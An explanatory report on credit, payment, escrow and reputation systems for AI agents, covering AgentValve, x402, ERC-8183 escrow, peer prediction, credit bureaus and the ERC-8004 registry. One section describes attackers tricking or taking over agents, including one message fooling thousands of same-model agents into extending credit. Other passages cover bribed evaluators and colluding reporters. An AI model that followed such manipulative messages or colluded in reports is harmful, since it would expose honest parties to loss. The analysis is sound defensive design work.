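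AgentValve relies on agents called TrustRoots, chosen in advance by whoever sets up the system. Their honesty is an assumption of the proofs. A new seller can pay a non-refundable fee to get a link of the same value from a TrustRoot. A seller that pays 50 for a link and then steals 50 gains nothing, and splitting the fee among many identities doesn't help.

After that, a seller can gain capacity without paying for it. If it does a job for 5 and satisfies the buyer, it gains a new link worth 5 and has probably made a profit on the job too. After a hundred such jobs, it could have 500 of new capacity to exploit. Estevez's cap prevents this kind of growth for borrowers, but AgentValve has no equivalent for sellers. Bazaar has the same weakness, since its users can defraud others by up to the value of their valid trades.

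### When trusted agents are deceived

If an attacker persuades an honest agent to extend it a credit line of 50, a cut of 20 becomes 70. The damage is worse if the attacker takes control of the agent. Suppose A has lent the attacker 10, and other honest agents let A owe them up to 100. If the attacker takes over A, it can use all 100, plus the 10 that C has lent it.

This is a particular concern for AI agents because many may run the same model. A message that tricks one agent into extending a credit line of 10 may trick a thousand, and the cut then grows to 10,000. The cut still bounds the loss, but nobody can know its size in advance.

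Buyers may also not notice they have been cheated. If B can't tell that a translation is wrong and gives no feedback, AgentValve releases the reserved capacity, and the attacker can use it to cheat again. With a cut of 20 and a deadline of one day, honest agents could lose 140 in a week. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their bound applies to the amount at risk at any one moment, not to the total loss over time.

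If the deceived buyers report that they are satisfied, the cut grows. Suppose they spend the full 20 on worthless work and approve all of it. Their approval releases the 20 they had reserved and adds 20 in direct links, raising the cut to 40. If they keep spending as much as the contract allows, the next round raises it to 80, and after ten rounds it exceeds 20,000. A longer deadline gives buyers more time to find mistakes but ties up honest agents' capacity for longer, so it helps only if buyers can check the work.

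## Payments, escrow and proof that a service was delivered

Agents can avoid lending to one another by paying for each job when they buy it. Several open protocols let software pay this way, including x402, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP). These protocols provide good evidence that a buyer paid, but not that the buyer received what it paid for.

### An x402 payment, step by step

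Suppose B wants a short translation from A's web server, and A charges one cent.

1. B requests the translation, much as a browser requests a web page.
2. The server replies with status code 402, "Payment Required", which had lain dormant in the web's standards. PayAI, which publishes a copy of the x402 specification, explains that the reply lists the payments A will accept.
3. B picks one, signs an authorisation for one cent and repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
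4. A facilitator, a service that deals with the blockchain on A's behalf, checks that the authorisation is valid.
5. A's server translates the text.
6. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee. One cent moves from B's wallet to A's, usually in USDC, a stablecoin designed to be worth one US dollar.
7. The server sends B the translation and a receipt for the payment.

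Cloudflare notes that the facilitator does not hold the money. Sellers don't have to use one, but in practice a few facilitators dominate. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that one handled 64% of payments on Base, the blockchain with the most x402 traffic. Agents also rely on Circle, the company that issues the coin USDC. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, USDC made up 99.6% of the value that Hodge (2026) traced for the analysis company TRM Labs.

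The blockchain records the two wallets, the amount and the time. The request and the reply happen elsewhere, so the public record doesn't show what B bought or whether A delivered it.

x402 is mainly a way to pay at the time of purchase. Coinbase, which developed it, says sellers can also charge for actual use up to an agreed maximum, or settle a batch of payments later. Circle runs a service that collects signed authorisations and settles only the net amounts, which is a form of clearing with Circle as the operator. A seller that waits for its money is giving a little credit, but x402 itself has no credit lines and keeps no running account of what each buyer owes.

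The order of steps 5 and 6 determines who bears the risk. In two tests of x402's reference software, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026, *SoK*) made settlement fail after the server had accepted a request. Both times, the server did the work and received nothing. Taking payment first protected the seller, but in two other tests the buyer then paid without getting the service. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes similar problems that developers met outside the laboratory. One program kept finished work after the payment had failed, and another did paid work without collecting the money.

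### AP2 and the Machine Payments Protocol

AP2 deals with authorisation, the extra requirement that Gong identified for purchases by agents. The owner signs a statement of what the agent may buy, the agent presents it when it buys something, and the seller or payment company checks it before taking the money. The signed statement is evidence of who approved the purchase, which could help settle a dispute between B's owner and a bank.

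Payments can go through existing systems, so banks, card networks and payment processors mostly keep their roles. According to OpenZeppelin (2026), Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, in April 2026. Major card networks belong to the alliance's payments group. AP2 does not lend money. If B's owner pays by credit card, the card issuer lends to the owner, whose credit history it can check, rather than to B.

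Stripe and Tempo built MPP, with contributions from Visa. Hodge describes it as a way for machines to pay one another for online services, such as running an AI model. According to Sun and colleagues, MPP is like x402 in that the buyer authorises payment on agreed terms. The authorisation is evidence of what the buyer agreed to pay, but it doesn't by itself give the buyer credit. MPP settled about $25,000 across 115,000 payments in its first few weeks, from mid-March 2026, according to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*.

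### How much agents pay one another

Published figures for x402 seem to conflict, mainly because they cover different blockchains and dates. Chainalysis, another analysis company, counted over 100 million payments on Base in about three quarters, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone*. The table compares this count with those of the researchers already mentioned.

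| Count | Blockchains | Period | Payments | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chainalysis | Base | About three quarters | Over 100 million | Not given |
| Ling and colleagues | Base | September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Solana | September 2025 to June 2026 | 49.5 million | $9.0 million |
| Hodge | Base, Solana, Polygon | May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
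| Jin and colleagues | Base | 30 days to August 2026 | 11.6 million | $0.6 million |

Ling and colleagues' two rows add up to 186 million payments worth $53 million, close to Hodge's totals. Both studies count only payments that went through known facilitators. Facilitators' wallets also handle unrelated business, so counting every USDC transfer from any wallet that ever relayed such a payment would give a total of $42 billion.

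Other figures differ because analysts remove suspicious payments. Visa's adjusted total is $15.0 million across 109.6 million payments. *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, from a16z crypto, compares three figures for one 30-day period: $24 million reported, $3 million found on the blockchain, and $1.6 million after an analyst removed wash trades, in which people in effect pay themselves.

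Wash trading is cheap because facilitators pay the transaction fees, and it can raise a service's place in public rankings that favor services with many payments. Ling and colleagues found that 21% of payments on Base went from a wallet to itself or circulated within a closed group. Another 64% stayed within groups of wallets that seemed linked, for example by a shared source of money. Three wallets made 27 million payments to themselves in November 2025 and stopped within two seconds of one another. Some of the linked groups may be genuine businesses moving their customers' money, so the 64% does not prove fraud. Even so, ratings derived from payment histories may be unreliable.

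Identifying AI agents is harder still, since a simple script leaves the same payment record. Hodge first removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Under a loose test, Hodge then counted payers as agents if their payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size. A strict test also required that they keep paying for months and either appear in the ERC-8004 agent registry or pay several sellers. Agents accounted for 7.5% of the remaining money (roughly $1.9 million) under the loose test and 0.6% (roughly $150,000) under the strict one. An agent that keeps buying the same service at the same price fails both tests, so even the higher figure may be too low.

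Neither study measured how much of this trade had an agent on both sides, because the seller may be an ordinary web service. The nearest evidence is that hardly any wallets pay each other in both directions. Ling and colleagues measured this at 0.025, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 means that every payer is also paid by those it pays. Most payments go from a cluster of buyers to one seller and stop there. An ordinary market for data could look the same, but this pattern leaves few loops of debt to clear. Mutual credit would also do little for buyers that have nothing to sell.

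### Escrow with an evaluator

Sun and colleagues point out that x402, AP2 and MPP all authorise payment without establishing that the work meets the buyer's requirements. A common remedy is escrow, in which a third party or a smart contract holds the money until someone approves the work. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard version for agents. Suppose B wants a $50 translation from A:

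1. B creates a job that names A as provider, sets a deadline and names an evaluator.
2. B and A agree on the price, and B pays $50 into the contract.
3. A submits a reference to the finished translation, such as a digital fingerprint of the file.
4. The evaluator either approves the work, which releases the $50 to A, or rejects it, which refunds B.
5. If the evaluator has done neither by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund to B.

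B can't take the money back while A is working, and A can't collect it without the evaluator's approval. The evaluator can be a person, an agent or another smart contract. B can also be the evaluator, but then B could receive a good translation, say nothing and get its money back at the deadline.

Even an independent evaluator can leave A unpaid by failing to respond. Sun and colleagues tested this by comparing three kinds of evaluator in deliberately difficult cases. The jobs had an objectively correct answer, the fingerprint of a document.

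| Evaluator | Wrong work paid | Correct work paid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whoever controls a named account | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| A program that only the named account can run | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| A program that the provider can also run | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

The researchers designed the cases to expose these failures, so the rates don't measure how often they occur in practice. The program stopped payment for wrong answers, but honest providers couldn't count on payment until they could run the program themselves.

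If an evaluator approves a useless translation, the contract's record can't reveal the mistake. It contains the file's fingerprint and the evaluator's approval, which could look the same for an excellent translation.

### How far to trust an evaluator

An owner could hire a language model as the evaluator. Sun and colleagues asked 14 models to judge 120 answers that people had already scored for helpfulness. By those scores, 48 were acceptable and 72 were not. The table shows the results for four of the models.

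| Model | Bad answers approved (of 72) | Acceptable answers not approved (of 48) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 | 19 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 | 25 |

The stricter models protected buyers but harmed honest providers. Human scores are an imperfect standard, particularly for borderline answers, and stronger models may do better. Still, a seller would be unwise to let a large payment depend on any of these four models.

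Adding evaluators helps less than one might expect, because they make the same mistakes. When Sun and colleagues also required approval from a Gemma model, the 19 bad answers approved by Qwen3.5 9B fell only to 17. Gemma did not object to any of them. The other two dropped out because Gemma gave no usable verdict. If evaluators are equally accurate and their errors have correlation ρ, the average of n votes is only as reliable as that of

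n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent evaluators. With ρ = 0.3, seven evaluators are worth 2.5 independent ones, and no number is worth more than 3.3.

Evaluators can also cheat. Another survey, also titled *SoK* (2026), describes providers that bribe an evaluator, run the evaluator themselves or create many fake evaluators, hoping one gets the job. In an online discussion of *ERC-8183*, a contributor proposed requiring a minimum deposit from evaluators and assigning them at random, with more work going to those with larger deposits.

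The deposit has to be large enough to make bribery unprofitable. Suppose a provider gains g from a false approval and needs t evaluators to approve it, and each false vote costs its evaluator a deposit b with probability q. Under Sun and colleagues' assumptions, direct bribery doesn't pay if

b > g / (tq).

If dishonest approval brings a total gain of $30, there are three evaluators, and the chance of punishment is 50%, each evaluator's deposit must exceed $20 to deter it. For a translation, it may be hard to prove that an approval was dishonest and not just mistaken, which lowers the chance of punishment. If that chance is close to zero, no practical deposit is large enough.

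### When the job costs a cent

Jin and colleagues found that x402 payments on Base averaged 5.5 cents. Cards don't work for payments that small, since a typical US online fee is 2.9% plus 30 cents. Evaluating whether a service was delivered can also cost more than the payment itself.

The ERC-8183 standard lets whoever runs the contract set the fees. MARC's *ERC-8183 Agentic Commerce* describes one small system that charges a 1% platform fee, which is a hundredth of a cent on a one-cent job. In the escrow system examined in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), an evaluator's fee also comes out of the provider's payment. At a similar percentage, the evaluator's fee on a one-cent translation would not cover the cost of reading it to check it.

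Blockchain fees alone could make escrow too expensive for small payments. Ling and colleagues' estimates imply that an x402 payment on Base costs its facilitator 0.1 to 0.26 cents. Escrow needs at least five transactions: creating the job, setting its price, funding it, submitting the work and approving it. If each costs about the same as an x402 payment, the total is 0.5 to 1.3 cents, which is at least half of a one-cent payment, or about 10% to 24% of the average one.

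Buyers can spread these costs by putting many jobs into one escrow. For example, B could fund 1,000 one-cent translations with $10 and have the evaluator read 20 at random. If 10% of the translations are bad, the evaluator has an 88% chance of finding at least one. If 1% are bad, the chance is only 18%, so sampling works best against sellers that cheat often.

### Checks that don't need an opinion

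Some work is easy for a program to check. If A sorts a list for B, a program can confirm that the items are in order and that none are missing or extra. The buyer must state the condition carefully, including the format. In 64 attempts at the fingerprint task, language-model agents always got the correct result from their tools, but only 55 answers met the strict format. The other nine also passed after a simple clean-up rule was applied.

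If nobody can check an answer directly, a second agent can repeat the computation. Doing this every time doubles the computation needed, so some systems accept a result unless someone challenges it before a deadline. These systems depend on at least one honest challenger having the time and a reason to check. Comparing two results is simple for arithmetic but not for translation, where two good versions will usually differ.

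A seller can also prove which program it ran. One way is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that a particular program produced a result, which anyone can check without repeating the work. Sun and colleagues rate it the strongest of the methods they compared for rejecting false results, although producing the proof can be slow and expensive. Alternatively, a secure chip can sign a statement about the program it ran, but this requires trust in the chip's maker.

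These methods could show B that A used the translation model it advertised rather than a cheaper one, but not that the translation is correct.

People can settle the remaining disputes. Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service, selects jurors in proportion to their deposits, so splitting a deposit among fake identities doesn't improve anyone's chances of selection. Jurors need evidence, time and pay, so using them makes sense for a dispute over a $5,000 report but not over a one-cent search.

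### Paying buyers for reports that match

Peer prediction gets information about quality from buyers, without using a judge. It pays each buyer for a report, and the amount depends on how the report compares with another buyer's. Jurca and Faltings built an early version for software agents.

Suppose B and C each buy a translation from the same seller. Suppose also that 95% of sellers are good and satisfy a buyer 90% of the time, while the rest satisfy a buyer 20% of the time. Overall, buyers are satisfied with 86.5% of jobs. If B gets a bad translation, it should suspect the seller, but there is still a 69% chance that C was satisfied.

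A flat reward for matching reports would therefore encourage B to lie, because praise is more likely than a complaint to match C's report. The solution is to pay more for matching on the rarer report. Dividing one cent by each report's usual frequency gives 1.16 cents for matching praise and 7.41 cents for matching complaints. If C reports honestly, B can expect these rewards in cents:

| B's translation | B praises the seller | B complains |
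| --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 1.03 | 0.80 |
| Bad | 0.80 | 2.28 |

B now earns the most, 1.20 cents on average, by telling the truth in both cases. But it can earn 1 cent on average by praising every seller without looking, so it will check the translation only if checking costs less than 0.2 cents.

The scheme also depends on C being honest. If B and C agree to complain about everything, their reports always match, and each earns 7.41 cents. The operator can remove that incentive by updating the rates as reports come in. If everyone complained, a complaint would pay only 1 cent, less than honest reporters earn on average. But reporters could then agree to praise sellers whose names begin with A to M and complain about all the others. If each group has half the sellers, every report matches and pays 2 cents.

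Copies of the same model might do something similar without agreeing to, for example by praising every seller that writes confidently. Their reports would match because they share a bias, and the payments would reward that bias.

### Which services can do without a judge

| Service | Possible check | What the parties still rely on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting a list or finding a file with a known fingerprint | A smart contract | A correctly written condition |
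| Running a particular program or model | A proof, secure hardware or a repeat run | The proof method, the chip's maker or an honest challenger |
| Copying a figure from a named database | Comparison with the database | The database |
| Writing software | Automated tests | Tests that cover what matters |
| Translating, summarising or researching | A person or a model | That evaluator's judgement |

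The first two kinds of service do not need a trusted judge if someone has written down exactly what counts as success. Copied data and software are only partly checkable, because the database may be wrong and a program can pass every test but still fail in use.

Somebody has to judge whether a translation is good. If a translation costs a cent, B will probably do best to pay in advance, check a few translations itself and stop buying from a seller that does bad work. B loses little that way, but each new buyer has to test the seller for itself unless earlier buyers share what they learned.

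## Credit bureaus: what is reported, to whom and for how long

A credit bureau collects reports from lenders on which borrowers have repaid and which have defaulted, and sells them to other lenders. It can't force anyone to pay, so a report hurts a defaulter only if later lenders read it and act on it.

### How a report reaches the next lender

Suppose a company borrows from a bank and stops paying.

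1. The bank includes the missed payments in its next regular report to the bureau.
2. The bureau matches the report to the company's file, using details such as its legal name, address and registration number.
3. The company applies for a loan elsewhere, and the second lender buys the file or a score based on it.
4. The second lender refuses, or charges more to cover the risk.

Credit reporting works only if the bureau can match each report to the right borrower. Yang's *Credit Market Consequences of Improved Personal Identification* describes an experiment in Malawi in which randomly selected loan applicants were fingerprinted so that the lender could recognise past defaulters and refuse them new loans. Repayment rose substantially among the borrowers most likely to default and did not change among the rest.

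Bureaus differ in what they collect. The research organisation PERC (2013) contrasts negative-only reporting with full-file reporting, which adds details such as how much a borrower owes and its credit limits. C could learn from a full file that B already owes work to forty others. PERC cites Japan as an example where each report covers only one sector, such as banking or retail, so a lender there could miss debts in other sectors.

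### Better choices and better behaviour

A bureau can reduce defaults without changing any agent's behaviour. Suppose 90 of every 100 agents that buy on credit always pay and 10 never do. A seller that can't tell them apart must charge 11% above cost to break even. If a bureau identifies 8 of the 10, the seller can turn those away and charge only 2% above cost.

In Pagano and Jappelli's 1993 model of this selection effect, each bank knows its established local customers but not people who have just moved to the area. Banks therefore gain more from sharing files when customers move often, and less when sharing helps rivals poach their best customers.

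A bureau also gives borrowers a reason to repay, because other lenders will learn of a default. Padilla and Pagano showed in 2000 that sharing too much can weaken this incentive. If lenders share only defaults, a good borrower tries hard to avoid one, because other lenders would take it as a sign of a bad borrower. If lenders also share everything else they know about the borrower's quality, a default changes other lenders' opinion less. The fullest file is therefore best for choosing borrowers, but it may not give them the strongest reason to repay.

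*Credit Information Systems in Less Developed Countries* (2007) estimates that better screening (the selection effect) cut arrears at a microfinance lender in Guatemala by 1 to 3 percentage points in the six months after each branch started using a bureau.

Brown and Zehnder (2006), in *Credit Reporting, Relationship Banking, and Loan Repayment*, tested how a credit registry affects behaviour in a laboratory market where nobody could enforce repayment. When borrowers and lenders could not trade with each other repeatedly, lenders rightly expected defaults and the market collapsed. Adding a registry significantly raised both repayment and lending. When the same pairs could trade again, lasting relationships kept repayment high without a registry, and adding one barely changed repayment. The registry did make lasting relationships less common and made it harder for lenders to profit from captive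 borrowers.

For agents, this suggests that a registry matters most for first purchases and one-off deals. Those may be a minority, since most transfers in AgentValve's Ethereum data were between repeat partners.

### The law merchant

A registry also needs people to file reports and read them. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, model how medieval merchants might have managed this. Their "law merchant" is a judge who settles disputes and keeps records but can't force anyone to pay. Traders never meet the same partner twice and know nothing about a new partner unless they ask the judge. Each trade has six steps:

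1. Each trader may pay the judge to find out whether the other has any unpaid judgments. Both traders learn who asked and what the judge replied.
2. They trade, and each either deals honestly or cheats.
3. A victim of cheating can pay to bring a complaint, but only after having queried the judge in step 1.
4. The judge investigates and orders a proven cheat to pay compensation.
5. The cheat pays or refuses.
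6. The judge permanently records any judgment that remains unpaid.

Traders deal honestly only if both have queried the judge and neither has an unpaid judgment. Otherwise they in effect refuse to trade.

The restriction on complaints makes traders check. If everyone is honest, a query never turns up anything, so each trader would rather save the fee and let others check. But a trader who skips the query can't complain, and a partner who knows this will cheat. Traders therefore pay for queries to protect themselves, and this shuts out anyone with an unpaid judgment. The fees also give the judge an income when there are no disputes.

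Compensation gives victims a reason to complain, since without it they would be paying to punish someone they will never meet again. Cheats have a reason to pay it because doing so keeps their record clear. The judge only needs to tell traders whether a judgment is outstanding, which takes much less work than giving them a full history.

The amount of compensation has to be right. Suppose honest trade is worth 1 to each trader, and cheating an honest partner is worth *a* to the cheat. A query costs *Q*, a complaint costs *C*, and *γ* is the discount factor. Compensation costs the cheat *P*, but the victim receives a smaller amount, *J*, if the cheat has to sell assets at a loss to pay it.

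| Requirement | Condition | What happens otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheating doesn't pay | P ≥ a − 1 | Traders cheat and treat compensation as a fee |
| Victims complain | J ≥ C | The judge never hears about the cheating |
| Cheats pay up | P ≤ γ(1 − Q) / (1 − γ) | Cheats give up future trade instead, so complaining is pointless |

In one of the paper's examples, an honest trade earns a profit of 1 and cheating earns 7. A query costs 1/3, a complaint costs 3, and half of any compensation is lost in the transfer. With γ = 0.9, the system only just works. Paying 6 in compensation wipes out the cheat's extra profit, and the victim receives 3, which covers the cost of complaining. The cheat's future trade is also worth 6, just enough to make paying worthwhile. The threat of a complaint therefore stops everyone from cheating, and traders only ever pay for queries.

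The model assumes that the judge can always discover who cheated, which is a strong assumption for work like translation. Its historical basis is also disputed. The Champagne fairs, a centre of European trade in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, partly inspired the model, but Edwards and Ogilvie find in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* that public institutions enforced contracts there. The fairs are therefore weak evidence that such a system can work without a state.

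### Judges who take bribes

A dishonest judge could threaten to invent an unpaid judgment unless an honest trader pays a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that traders can resist if they expect anyone who pays once to face the same demand in every later trade. Paying then buys only one more trade, so it is better to refuse and miss that trade. The judge receives no bribe and loses the query fee, so the threat isn't worth making. This works if

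a ≤ 1 + (1 − Q)(2γ − 1) / (1 − γ).

In the example above, the right-hand side is about 6.3, so a = 7 is too high. A trader might do better to pay a small bribe, cheat the next partner and leave the market. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.91 is enough to prevent this.

A trader with an unpaid judgment could bribe the judge to hide it, then cheat the next partner and share the profit with the judge. This is harder to prevent, and Milgrom and colleagues leave the problem unsolved. A public blockchain would help, because a judge can't hide an entry that everyone can read, but it wouldn't stop a judge from taking a bribe before ruling.

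### A registry that agents can ignore

If a registry is free to read and accepts complaints from anyone, agents that don't check it lose only the protection that checking gives them, which may be worth very little. Suppose a bad seller costs a buyer 5 cents and 1% of sellers have bad records. A check then saves the buyer at most 0.05 cents on average, which may be less than the cost of the computation needed to read and interpret the record.

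If buyers stop checking records, a bad one no longer loses a seller business, and cheating becomes profitable again. Cheating may therefore persist at the level where checking is barely worthwhile. Complaints have a similar problem, because a buyer that reports a bad one-cent translation does the work while other buyers benefit.

Many credit bureaus encourage lenders to report by letting them read files only if they also supply reports. A public blockchain can't do that, since anyone can read it. A registry could instead copy the law merchant and accept complaints only from buyers that logged a signed query before the purchase. Sellers would need to see that query, and the registry would need someone to judge complaints and award compensation.

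### What happens when records expire

US law requires bureaus to delete bankruptcies after ten years and most other negative entries after seven. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, used the ten-year rule to study what lenders do when they lose accurate information. The main data, from the credit bureau Experian, covered about 44,000 people with a past bankruptcy and 20,000 without one. Because the law sets the deletion date regardless of the borrower's circumstances, Musto could compare people whose bankruptcy had just been deleted with people whose bankruptcy still showed.

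The effect was largest for people whose credit files were good apart from a past bankruptcy. Those with scores in the 40th to 50th percentile overtook another 19% of the population, and card limits among the better-scoring group rose by about $1,800. Those with the lowest scores saw almost no change.

The improvement in scores disappeared within about a year. Roughly three years after the study began, people whose bankruptcy entry had been deleted owed about $8,200 more than their original debts and scores predicted, and were more likely to be behind on payments. Musto concludes that deletion led to excessive credit. Liberty Street Economics' *Do Credit Markets Watch the Waving Flag of Bankruptcy?* (2017) compares people of the same age and credit score and finds that those with a hidden bankruptcy were much more likely to fall behind on their credit cards, so the old entries evidently still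 helped predict missed payments.

### The case for forgetting

Permanent records also have a drawback, because a borrower who can never get another loan has no chance to do better. *Bankruptcy* (Elul and Gottardi, 2014) models borrowers who need a new loan for each project. Safe borrowers always succeed, while risky ones succeed more often if they make an effort. Lenders can't see which type a borrower is or how hard it tries, but a default reveals that it is risky.

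A simplified example shows how forgetting can help. Suppose a project needs a loan of 1 and returns 2 if it succeeds. A risky borrower succeeds 80% of the time with effort and 40% without, and effort costs the borrower 0.32.

If the lender knows the borrower is risky, it must ask for at least 1.25 back. Effort then adds 0.4 × (2 − 1.25) = 0.30 to the borrower's expected profit, which is less than the effort costs. The borrower wouldn't make the effort, so the lender refuses the loan, even though the project would be worthwhile with effort.

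Now suppose the bureau deletes the default, and half of all borrowers with clean files are safe. The lender can expect 90% of them to repay, so it asks for 1.11 in repayment. Effort is now worth 0.4 × (2 − 1.11) = 0.36 to the borrower, so the borrower tries and the lender makes the loan.

The drawback of forgetting defaults is that borrowers have less to fear from a first one. Elul and Gottardi find that some forgetting raises total welfare if effort isn't too burdensome and there aren't too many risky borrowers, but that never reporting defaults is best only in extreme cases. No lender would choose to ignore a default it can see, so a regulator has to impose forgetting. Of the 113 countries with credit bureaus in January 2007, over 90% limited how long bureaus could report negative information.

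Deleting records of defaults can make borrowing harder for people who have never defaulted. In 2012, a new law in Chile made bureaus stop reporting the defaults of 2.8 million people, 21% of adults, who each had less than about $5,000 in default. *The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information* (Liberman, Neilson and colleagues, 2018) estimates that borrowing rose by about 12% among people who then looked safer to lenders and fell by 6% among those who looked riskier. Poorer people with no defaults saw some of the largest increases in predicted risk. Total borrowing by the two groups fell by 3.5%, and the paper estimates that welfare fell too. Because the deletion happened only once, it is a poor test of how people behave when they know that every default will eventually expire.

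*Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* (Jansen, Nagel et al., 2022) found that deleting bankruptcy records helped former bankrupts substantially but modestly reduced total welfare. Letting records expire therefore looks more like a transfer to past defaulters than a gain for everyone. The case for expiry is stronger when records contain many errors, because it lets wrongly excluded agents back in.

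### Records that cannot be erased

*The Agent Economy* proposes signed records of agents' misbehaviour with persistent consequences. If the records are on a public blockchain, a registry can tell readers to disregard those more than a year old, but Elul and Gottardi's argument suggests that readers will use them anyway. The registry could instead put only the records' digital fingerprints on the blockchain, keep the records elsewhere and delete them later, but somebody may have kept copies.

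Old entries may also be poor evidence about a software agent, because a complaint from last year may concern a model that the owner has since replaced. But if replacing the model cleared the record, owners could switch models after every default. A registry could instead let complaints about quality lapse when the model changes and keep unpaid debts on the owner's record. This works only if the owner can't easily return under a new identity.

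### Credit scores for agents

Start-ups already discuss "credit scores for agents". *The Missing Layer*, by themachineagent, argues that agents need proof of completed work instead, though the writer is building a system to supply such proof. ASPERN's *Counterparty check*, another commercial project, reports separately on whether an agent receives independent payments, delivers work and responds to requests, and gives no overall score.

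A score for agents in an open network would lack much of what makes a credit bureau's files useful:

- **Durable legal identity.** A person or company can't easily escape its file, while an agent on a blockchain can create its own identity.
- **Lenders with money at risk.** A bank reports missed payments from its own accounts, on loans it made with its own money. An agent's reviewer may have risked nothing. By ASPERN's count, ten addresses wrote 44% of 681,217 agent ratings.
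- **Rights to dispute errors.** In the US, people can challenge an entry, and the bureau must normally investigate within 30 days and correct or delete anything it can't verify. An open registry may have nobody with the duty or the power to do this.
- **A regulator.** US law restricts who can obtain a file, for what purpose, and how long negative entries stay on it. Someone has to be able to enforce such rules against the registry and its readers.

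Agents with identified owners can rely partly on the existing credit reporting system. If B's owner buys translations by credit card and doesn't pay the bill, the card issuer can report the owner to a credit bureau. The owner's file would then help lenders judge whether the owner will pay B's bills, but it would not help B judge whether A's translations are good.

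## ERC-8004: a public reputation registry for agents and how it is used

ERC-8004 is a draft standard for keeping public records about AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026) lists the standard's authors as employees of MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase. Unlike a credit bureau, ERC-8004 has no operator, so anyone can register an agent, rate one or read the records.

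### From registration to feedback

Suppose A sells translations and B wants one.

1. A's owner registers A with the identity registry, a smart contract that creates a token with the next free number. The owner can transfer the token, so an identity can be sold.
2. The owner links the token to a registration file, which describes A and lists the addresses where other agents can reach it.
3. B finds A, reads its file and past feedback, and buys a translation, for example through x402. ERC-8004 does not handle payments.
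4. B sends the reputation registry a number and up to two tags that describe what the number measures. B can also link to a file with more detail, such as proof of payment.
5. B can later revoke this feedback. Anyone can attach a reply, so A could show that it gave B a refund.
6. For more valuable work, A can ask a named validator to check the job and enter a result from 0 to 100 in a third registry, for validation.

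The number can be negative and can have decimals. Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, the documentation for one copy of the contracts, gives the example of 9977 with two decimal places, which means 99.77 and could be the percentage of time an agent was available. In another record, 560 could be a response time in milliseconds.

| | On the blockchain | Usually elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | Number, owner, payment wallet, link to the file | Name, description, service addresses |
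| Feedback | Reviewer, number, tags, whether revoked, link to the file | Task details, proof of payment |
| Validation | Validator, result, links to the files | The work and the evidence |

The blockchain can also store a digital fingerprint of each feedback file, which reveals later changes to the file but can't restore it if it's deleted.

Revoking feedback marks the entry as revoked but does not delete it, and a careful reader can still find it. However, the registry's summary function leaves out revoked entries, so an agent can improve its average by paying an unhappy customer to revoke a complaint.

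The summary function returns the number of ratings and their average, but only for ratings from reviewers that the reader names. B therefore has to decide which reviewers to count before it can get an average for A.

### What the authors expected about fake identities

The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) kept ratings off the blockchain. The registry recorded only that a seller had authorised a customer to rate it, and customers had to register too. A version that Ethereum published later in 2025 put a score from 0 to 100 on the blockchain, but customers still needed the seller's signed permission to give one.

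*ERC-8004* acknowledged that requiring a seller's permission to leave feedback only partly reduced spam, because Sybil identities could still inflate the reputation of fake agents. An attacker who runs both the seller and its customers can give itself permission. In the public discussion of the proposal, one contributor argued that the rule discouraged feedback without improving it. The rule could also have let a seller withhold permission from a customer who seemed likely to complain.

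The current version drops the requirement. Anyone can rate an agent except its owner and authorised operators, and an owner can get around this by opening a new wallet. ERC-8004 expects other developers to build reputation systems on top of the registry, for example by rating the reviewers. CryptoSlate describes the result as shared infrastructure for events, which marketplaces, insurers and auditors can each use to calculate their own scores.

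### What is running in autumn 2026

The identity and reputation registries have run on Ethereum since 29 January 2026. By September, according to Singh, they were on more than twenty networks, but the standard was still a draft and the official deployment did not include the validation registry. The designers had withdrawn that registry to rework it with specialists in secure hardware. Developers who want validation now have to arrange it with a particular provider.

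The rework has to define what a validator's result means. In the later discussion of *ERC-8004*, a contributor who runs a validation service distinguishes repeating a computation from judging whether an action is sensible. Either check can produce a score of 78, so the contributor proposes standard tags to identify the kind of check.

Registrations have grown quickly. The three busiest networks had 173,473 registered agents by 13 May 2026, and Zhang and colleagues report more than 550,000 agent identities on blockchains by October. The second count is broader, so the difference between the two overstates growth on those three networks.

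### Most registrations are not working agents

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, by Xiong, Li and colleagues, examines every identity and feedback event on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from launch to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
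| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Agents with feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |

Even the low figures for valid files with a service may overstate the number of working agents, because they include every listed service, whether or not it responds. Most agents on BNB Smart Chain have valid files, but many are near copies. A single description of a trading agent covers 49,187 agents across the three networks, almost all on BNB Smart Chain.

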